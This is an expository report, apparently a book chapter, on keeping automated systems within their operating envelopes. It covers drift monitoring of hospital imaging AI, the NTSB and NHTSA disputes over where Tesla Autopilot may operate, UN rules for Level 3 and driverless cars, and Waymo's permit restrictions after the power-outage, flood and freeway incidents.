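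If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would decide whether to force one (Marquette, 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). The case still appeared to be open in mid-October 2026. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) describes it as continuing, and its timeline lists no recall or closure.

### Slow departures in a hospital

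A system can leave its envelope within minutes, as when fog arrives, or over several months. For example, the share of a hospital's patients who are over 75 might rise from 20% to 35% while each patient's images still resemble some in the training data. A monitor that checks one input at a time would miss this change, so the hospital has to compare groups of patients over time, which is called drift monitoring.

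The easiest check is an attribute monitor. Medical image files normally record the scanner's make, model and software version, so a program can report the first image from a scanner not listed in the envelope on the day it arrives. The monitor will miss changes in an older scanner that don't alter these details, such as a part wearing out. Technicians can detect such changes by regularly scanning a phantom, a test object of known composition, and comparing the images.

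Changes in patients require statistics. The hospital chooses a reference period and compares it with recent weeks on properties such as age, image brightness and the share of scans that the model flags. Suppose that the model flagged 12% of 2,000 X-rays in the reference month and 15% of 2,000 this month. The standard error of the difference is

√[0.135 × 0.865 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)] ≈ 0.011

The increase of 0.03 is almost three standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. With only 200 X-rays a month, the same increase would be less than one standard error, and a small clinic couldn't distinguish it from chance. Watching more properties makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital tests 20 unrelated properties every month at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each month.

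A real change in the share of flagged scans can occur while the model is still working correctly. A winter outbreak of pneumonia should make a pneumonia model flag more patients, but a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look cloudy could cause the same increase. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a hospital in Michigan that switched off a sepsis model in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was producing spurious alerts. Staff could notice the failure because it caused extra alerts. If the model had instead begun to miss patients, no alert would have shown them the error.

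To count the patients a model missed, a hospital has to know who was ill, and it may learn this very late. Suppose a model checks 1,000 chest scans a month for early lung cancer, ten of the patients have it, and the model's sensitivity drops from 90% to 70% after a scanner upgrade. The model now misses three cancers a month instead of one. If missed cancers come to light after about a year, the hospital has to wait that long for the first month's full result. Seven detected out of ten would be only weak evidence of a drop, because a model with 90% sensitivity would detect seven or fewer in about 7% of months. Three months of data, with 21 detected out of 30, would be convincing, but they would be complete only 15 months after the upgrade. By then the model would have missed about 30 more cancers than it would have at 90% sensitivity.

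Early outcomes can mislead. Patients with a positive result get a follow-up test within days, so the hospital soon learns about false positives, while most patients with a negative result go home. Treatment can also hide whether an alert was correct. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the records may show a false alarm.

Hospitals can shorten the delay by having radiologists promptly read a random sample of the scans that the model cleared. If the disease is rare, they must read many scans to find a missed case. If the model in the example clears 900 scans a month, only about three contain a cancer, so a sample of 100 would usually include none. Radiologists could instead concentrate on scans that the model nearly flagged, but they would then overlook cancers in scans that it confidently cleared.

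Monitoring a model's accuracy is a poor substitute for monitoring its inputs. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) studied chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19. They concluded that a model's performance alone was not a good indicator of whether the data had changed, and that detecting a change depended heavily on the number of images. A hospital that monitors only the inputs may learn within weeks that its patients have changed, but not whether the model still works for them.

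## Tesla Autopilot and the dispute over restricting where it works

A car's software can often tell what kind of road it is on, but Tesla and American safety investigators have disagreed for years about whether Autopilot should switch off on unsuitable roads. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is simpler than Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Tesla system that NHTSA is investigating for crashes in poor visibility, but the driver has to supervise both.

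### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. An articulated lorry coming the other way turned left across its path. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). US-27A has four lanes divided by a strip of earth. Side roads meet it directly and traffic can cross it, unlike on a limited-access road, which vehicles can enter and leave only by ramps. Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the car's emergency braking to detect crossing traffic. No other maker that NHTSA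 contacted had designed its emergency braking to do so.

In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer "only on highways and limited-access roads". On the next page it described suitable roads as those "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway. A driver who read only the first page could reasonably have thought the road was inside the operating envelope, but the second page clearly excluded it.

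The NTSB calls written advice like this a soft constraint, and it calls a limit that the software imposes a hard constraint. Autopilot had several hard constraints. It would not start unless the driver wore a seat belt, and it held the car to 45 mph where it could not detect the speed limit. It had no hard constraint on the type of road, so drivers could use it wherever it detected lane markings.

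Tesla's software used commercial map data to sort roads into "preferred" and "non-preferred". Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, which has two lanes and no central divider. The software classed that road as non-preferred, but its only restriction was to cap the car's speed at 5 mph above the limit. It classed US-27A as preferred because of the divider, and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. A lock based on Tesla's existing labels would have left Autopilot available at the place where the driver died. To enforce the manual's stricter wording, Tesla would have had to check for ramps instead of a divider.

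The driver had also paid little attention. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and sounded a chime after six of them, but he could restart the warning sequence by touching the wheel. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. It blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, and named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

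### Advice to six manufacturers

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that six makers of Level 2 systems (Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo) build in safeguards limiting use of the systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked them to find a better way to check whether drivers were paying attention, because a hand on the wheel shows little about where someone is looking. It asked NHTSA, which can order recalls, to develop a way to verify that makers had installed the safeguards limiting use.

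Tesla had already updated Autopilot in September 2016. At speeds above 45 mph on preferred roads, the first warning now came after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel, compared with up to five before. A driver who received three warnings temporarily lost Autosteer. The class of road now affected the timing of warnings, but a driver could still switch Autopilot on anywhere with adequate lane markings.

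The other five makers told the NTSB what steps they were taking or planning. By January 2020 the NTSB had rated all five responses acceptable, according to its report *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. That rating covers plans as well as finished work, so it does not prove that every maker's cars had a lock. Tesla sent no official response to either recommendation, although it gave investigators a diagram of its new warning times.

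NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no current plans to develop the verification method and would instead use its enforcement powers if it found a pattern of defects. The NTSB called this approach "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur.

In October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, who then chaired the NTSB, wrote to Elon Musk to complain that Tesla had still not responded after four years (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* marks a related request to two trade associations as closed in September 2024, but as of August 2026 it did not mark the requests to the manufacturers and NHTSA as closed.

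### Would a road lock have prevented the later crashes?

The NTSB investigated four Tesla crashes that happened between May 2016 and March 2019 while Autopilot was on. All but the one in Culver City were fatal. The last column of the table assumes a lock that allows Autopilot only on limited-access roads.

| Crash | What the car hit | Road | Would the lock have kept Autopilot off? |
|---|---|---|---|
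| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | A lorry crossing its path | Divided highway with side roads | Yes |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A stationary fire engine | Freeway | No |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | A damaged crash cushion where two freeways divide | Freeway | No |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | A lorry crossing its path | Divided highway with side roads | Yes |

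In the Mountain View crash, Autosteer steered the car into the triangle of road between a freeway and an exit less than six seconds before the impact. The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The NTSB noted that the lane markings were faded. Tesla's guidance also excluded roads with faded markings, but a lock based on road class would not have detected them. The crash cushion had not worked since another collision 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the driver would probably have survived if the state had repaired it.

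The Delray Beach crash is the best case for a lock. The road, US 441, had 34 side roads and private driveways along a five-mile stretch. The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before his car struck the lorry at 69 mph, and the car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed Autopilot would not have displayed its first warning for about 25 seconds, so the check on the driver's attention could not have warned him before the crash. A lock would have blocked Autosteer as soon as he tried to switch it on. He might still have missed the lorry while steering for himself, but he would have had a stronger reason to watch the road.

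The NTSB's criticism also became more direct. After the Williston crash, it described a design that let the driver disengage from driving and use Autopilot in ways inconsistent with the manual. After the Delray Beach crash, it listed two failures as contributing causes: Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) quoted the board's complaint that Delray Beach was the third fatal crash involving over-reliance on Autopilot and its operational design.

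### Who chooses the road?

Tesla told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain (ODD) did not apply to a Level 2 system "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It maintained that drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads if they stayed attentive and ready to take over.

Tesla defended its position by citing SAE International's standard on driving automation, which does not require a Level 2 feature to enforce its operational design domain (ODD). Tesla could therefore comply with the standard while selling a system that drivers could use outside its ODD. This does not make the limits irrelevant, especially since Tesla had published them itself.

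A better argument for Tesla's position is that drivers can see things a map leaves out, such as roadworks or a tractor pulling out of a field. A lock based on an outdated map might block Autopilot on a suitable road or switch it off in the middle of a bend. An attentive driver on a quiet rural road may also be safer with lane-keeping than without it, and a lock would remove that benefit to protect inattentive drivers.

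The NTSB replied that drivers cannot be relied on to stay attentive. It cited decades of research showing that people monitor automation poorly, particularly when it works well for long periods. Hart added that few owners read the manual, and that some who do will test the car's limits. In the board's view, leaving the decision to drivers created "a system designed to fail", because Tesla knew where Autopilot was unsuitable and had the technology to recognise those roads.

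Tesla relied on drivers to judge where to use Autopilot, and it could have measured how well they did so because its cars recorded how owners used the system. When the NTSB asked for any study of owners' habits, Tesla's lawyer answered that the company had no such analysis and based its views on engineering experience, complaints, social media and similar sources, which he called "subjective and anecdotal".

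Drivers also have to know that choosing where to use Autopilot is up to them. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA warns that the name "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the system too much. Other makers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". A driver who believes the car is in charge is unlikely to consider whether the road is suitable.

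As a compromise, Tesla could have disabled Autopilot on roads with frequent crossings while leaving it available on quieter undivided roads where tests showed it worked. That would have required a more precise envelope than the one in the manual, and evidence to support it.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after Williston and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. The NTSB later criticised NHTSA for not examining how often drivers used Autopilot outside its envelope, or what would happen if they continued. NHTSA opened another investigation after Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and upgraded it on 8 June 2022 to an engineering analysis, EA22002. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the analysis covered 2,031,220 vehicles and closed on 25 April 2024.

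Investigators reviewed 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They examined 446 in detail, using video and data from the cars. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, though they had video and data for some.

| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes | What the finding concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something in its path | 211 | 13 | Mainly attention |
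| The car lost traction | 145 | 0 | Mainly the envelope |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 | Attention and the design of the controls |
| The car was using a test version of FSD | 75 | 1 | A different product |
| Other | 37 | 0 | Not specified |
| Excluded from the analysis | 377 | 15 | Another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated, or the cause was unclear |

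The 211 frontal crashes provide the strongest evidence about attention. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 with ten seconds or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight.

Five seconds is usually enough to react. A car at 100 km/h travels 139 m in that time and needs about 119 m to stop, assuming the dry-road braking from the worked motorway example and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. It could therefore stop before reaching a stationary obstacle five seconds ahead. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with suitable data, drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA noted that the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for driver engagement and still crashed, so the requirements were too weak.

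The operating envelope also matters in some frontal crashes. In July 2023 a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a lorry turning across its path, and someone died. The crash closely resembled the one in Williston seven years earlier. But NHTSA's published totals don't separate crashes by type of road, so they can't show how many a lock would have prevented.

The 145 losses of traction are a clearer sign that people used Autopilot in unsuitable conditions. They happened on slippery surfaces such as wet roads, and the car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip. In the 2016 manual, Tesla had described the cruise control as "primarily intended for driving on dry, straight roads". Restricting Autopilot to certain classes of road would not have helped on a wet freeway, but a lower speed limit in the wet, like the one in the worked motorway example, might have.

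In the third group, the driver apparently turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer was cancelled. Other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed on their own. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage people from steering.

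NHTSA concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on driver attention with few limits on where drivers could use Autopilot. Each fault makes the other worse, because an inattentive driver has more hazards to miss on roads with crossing traffic than on a freeway without it, and an attentive driver could deal with many of the hazards that Autopilot does not recognise.

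The investigation shows that many drivers had time to avoid a crash but did not, though its figures do not show how often Autopilot crashes or whether driving with it is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The 49 injuries that NHTSA attributes to the frontal crashes appear to come only from the 143 it examined in detail.

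### The recall and the doubts about it

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for all its cars with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, which NHTSA quotes, Tesla accepted that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This was a change from its earlier position that drivers alone were responsible for where they used the system.

Tesla sent the remedy to the cars as a software update. It made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from limited-access highways or while approaching traffic lights and stop signs. The remedy still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads named in the manual.

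When NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Cars had crashed after receiving the update, and NHTSA's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

NHTSA then asked Tesla for details of crashes in which Autopilot had been on during the 30 seconds before impact, including those in which the driver took over at the last moment. NHTSA also asked about other software updates since September 2023 that might be related to the crashes. If Tesla changed Autopilot several times in a few months, a later fall in crashes would not show that the recall had worked. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the query.

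### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Limited-access highways don't have stop signs, so this crash is also relevant to the dispute over where Autopilot should work.

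In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek.

Tesla appealed, and the argument now resembles its dispute with the NTSB. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to overturn the award, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

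A manufacturers' trade association that supports Tesla argues that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). This objection is strongest when a driver's conduct is hard to foresee. It is weaker for Autopilot because, by April 2019, Tesla knew of fatal crashes involving inattentive drivers, and the NTSB had recommended limiting its use and improving monitoring.

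The appeal could also affect how much a company pays for ignoring such advice. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on the $43 million compensation figure, that would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, while an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

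### California and the name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, challenged Tesla's advertising instead of its software. In 2022 it accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it adopted a judge's findings against Tesla and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state unless Tesla changed its marketing.

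In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada. Cruise control remained standard, but buyers who wanted the car to steer now had to pay for FSD. Cars that already had Autopilot kept it. In February, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licence.

### Which pressure changed the product?

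Advice had some effect on how Autopilot monitored drivers, though it is hard to separate from the effect of the crashes and investigations themselves. Tesla first updated the monitoring a year before the NTSB made its recommendations, and shortened the warning times again after the Mountain View crash. Despite eight years of public criticism, Tesla did not add a lock to restrict where the feature works.

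The recall changed more cars at once, and NHTSA could back its requests with legal powers that the NTSB lacked. But NHTSA had defined the problem as poor driver engagement, so Tesla responded mostly with more alerts and penalties. If NHTSA had treated use on unsuitable roads as a separate defect, it could have pressed for a remedy for that use.

The Benavides verdict has not yet visibly changed Autopilot. The full $243 million comes to only about $120 for each of the 2,031,220 cars in NHTSA's investigation. Tesla could treat one such award as a cost of doing business, but probably not a long series of them. If the appeals court upholds the verdict, other victims will have a stronger position in settlement talks.

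California probably had the most influence on the name, since Tesla dropped it under the threat of losing sales in the state. It is less clear why Tesla also stopped supplying Autosteer with new cars. The timing suggests that the ruling mattered, but Tesla also had a commercial incentive, since the change gave buyers a reason to subscribe to FSD.

None of these pressures led to the lock the NTSB requested. Tesla's manual for Autopilot excluded city streets, but FSD is meant to drive on them. For new cars, Tesla has therefore removed much of the conflict between its written advice and what its software allows by declaring a wider envelope.

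## Locks, permits and fallback rules for driverless vehicles

Tesla argued that the driver decides where to use Autopilot, but a robotaxi passenger chooses only the destination. The operator and the authorities therefore need other ways to keep the vehicle inside its operational design domain (ODD). A lock stops the system from starting outside the ODD. A permit allows the vehicle on public roads only under stated conditions. If conditions change during a trip, a fallback rule specifies how the vehicle must reach a safe state.

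### What a Level 3 car checks before it starts

A Level 3 car still has a driver to fall back on. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The system may switch on only if:

- the driver is in the seat, has fastened the belt and is available to take over
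- the system has passed its self-check, has no relevant fault and has a working data recorder
- the weather and the road allow it to operate
- the road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

If any of these conditions stops being true, the car must normally ask the driver to take over at once. The last condition is the kind of road lock the NTSB wanted from Tesla. The driver check is also stricter than checking for a hand on the wheel. The car must detect at least two signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls.

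The regulation sets the type of road for every maker, but each maker declares the other limits of its ODD. The maker must also list what the car measures and the situations in which the car will prompt the driver to take over. An approval authority assesses these documents and carries out spot checks and tests, which include verifying that the sensors reach as far as the maker claims.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

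After asking the driver to take over, the car keeps driving and must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless something serious has failed. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can't use the system again until the engine is restarted.

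At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the distances are

handover: 36.1 × 10 = 361 m

braking: 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 m

The car therefore travels 524 m before it stops, but the regulation requires its sensors to reach only 150 m ahead at this speed. That range is enough for an emergency stop behind a stationary car. It gives only about four seconds' notice of the edge of the ODD, so the system needs another way to predict the edge, such as a map.

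For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before reaching it even if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that means at least 524 m before the exit. For a cloudburst or unexpected roadworks, the car need not ask until it detects the problem. It can then slow down during the handover to shorten the distance it drives outside its ODD. If it brakes at 2 m/s² to 60 km/h and then stops as before, it needs about 296 m in total.

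Where the car stops also matters, because a stationary car is a nuisance in a traffic jam but may cause a crash in the fast lane of a flowing motorway. The regulation therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If it can't get there safely, it may still stop in its own lane.

### The new UN regulation

A UN forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, but they are not yet in force. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, they will become UN Regulation No. 185 and cover cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles.

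The manufacturer has to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle's system does not pose an unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). As under Regulation 157, the manufacturer describes the ODD and an approval authority decides whether to approve the vehicle. A parallel text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), gives countries with other systems of vehicle regulation a basis for their own rules. It calls for virtual, track and road tests, and for monitoring after the vehicles go into service.

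A safety case can cover hazards that no rule-writer listed, but it is harder to check than a fixed number of seconds or metres, so much depends on the skill of the authority that reviews it. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

### Waymo's two permits in California

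Waymo carries passengers without a driver in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve the operational design domain (ODD) that Waymo submits, and the Public Utilities Commission must approve its passenger safety plan.

On 21 November 2025 the California DMV enlarged the permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) shows the old and new maps). Waymo then had to update its passenger safety plan. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the update on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's decision (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The update covered the larger area and a new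 vehicle, the Ojai. Waymo states in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) that only the geographic part of its operational design domain has changed since March 2025.

The service area is easy to enforce because Waymo's app can refuse trips that start or end outside it, and the company's software chooses the route. Weather limits need more judgement, and Waymo enforces them largely across the whole fleet. It watches forecasts, official alerts and live conditions. When it expects flash floods, it pauses the service and shows riders a message in the app.

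Regulators can also narrow a permit after granting it. California rules from April 2026 allow the DMV to restrict part of a company's driverless operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on US 101, and the next day another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

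Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of similar incidents, recalled its fleet to change the software, and resumed in July. The DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Regulation 157 gives roadworks as an example of an event that may require handing over to the driver, but a robotaxi has to deal with them itself.

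In late November 2026 Waymo was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in every state. It had launched in Denver in September but was still testing in snow, and it had paused its Bay Area service because of approaching storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

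During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars stopped in the road for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data cited by city officials (ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation agency. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the streets.

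Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute in total. Waits stay short if the cars send 30 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this, because the limit depends on how many cars need help at the same time.

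Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but cars will also make some crossings without the human check that Waymo originally thought prudent.

The definition of a minimal risk condition sets no minimum standard for how safe the stopped vehicle must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues for adding one. In his view, a vehicle arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not.

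### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA said a software fault could let a car slow down "and then drive into standing water on higher speed roadways", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and sent out an interim update while it worked on a full repair.

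A month later, a Waymo car stalled in Atlanta with water near its headlights. The company paused service in six cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo says its cars can handle heavy rain, but it may stop them during intense rain or when flash flooding is possible.

San Francisco had its wettest 18 November since 1918. Waymo had reduced its fleet in response to the forecast, but at least five cars still got stuck in flooded streets before it suspended service. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction until remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

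Rainfall is a poor substitute for the depth of water on the road, which also depends on drains and slopes. In a draft of EU approval rules, the European Commission (2021) listed a maximum fording depth, the deepest water a vehicle may drive through, separately from maximum rainfall. A depth limit would give an authority a definite value to test, but the car would still need a way to measure the water's depth before driving into it.

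### Leaving the envelope or failing inside it

These incidents call for different remedies, depending on whether the car was inside its envelope.

| Case | Relation to the envelope | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic lights | Inside, because Waymo had designed for them | Waymo changed how its cars handle power cuts |
| Flooded road in San Antonio | Left it, by driving from a passable road onto an impassable one | Waymo restricted service where flash floods may occur |
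| Freeway roadworks | Inside, because the permit covered freeways | The DMV removed freeways from the permit |

At the traffic lights, the cars were already where Waymo meant them to be, so a better lock would not have helped. Either the cars needed to manage without confirmation, or Waymo needed enough people to confirm. In San Antonio, the car needed to recognise the boundary. On the freeways, Waymo first tried to improve the software without changing the envelope. When the incidents continued, the DMV shrank the envelope.

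The classification depends on how the maker words its ODD. If Waymo had excluded citywide power cuts from its ODD, the same 1,600 stoppages would have counted as departures from the envelope, but the delay to the ambulance would not have changed.

### The price of a strict lock

The most obvious drawback is lost service. Without freeways, Waymo's trips can take longer and cost more, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The trips also pass more junctions and pedestrians, so the ban increases the risks there while removing those of freeway driving.

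Pauses may also make riders less safe. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that held during a storm, a rider who switched to an ordinary taxi would be more likely to be in such a crash. But the figure comes from the conditions in which Waymo chose to operate, so it is weak evidence about the days when Waymo pauses service.

A lock that reacts too readily during a trip causes abrupt stops. Some earlier Waymos reportedly halted in traffic because of small puddles. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) speculates that the newer software, which slowed for water without always stopping, was an overcorrection. Any designer faces the same trade-off between needless stops and driving into floods, because a shallow puddle and a deep flood can look alike from a distance.

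A robotaxi that stops halfway across a junction holds up everyone behind it, including people who never chose to ride in one, whereas a toxicity model that rejects a query only leaves the toxicologist without an answer. Refusing a trip before it starts causes much less disruption. On 18 November, Waymo suspended its service at about 11 a.m., when cars were already stuck in the water. Five days later, with more storms forecast, it suspended service at 4 a.m., before most people needed a ride.
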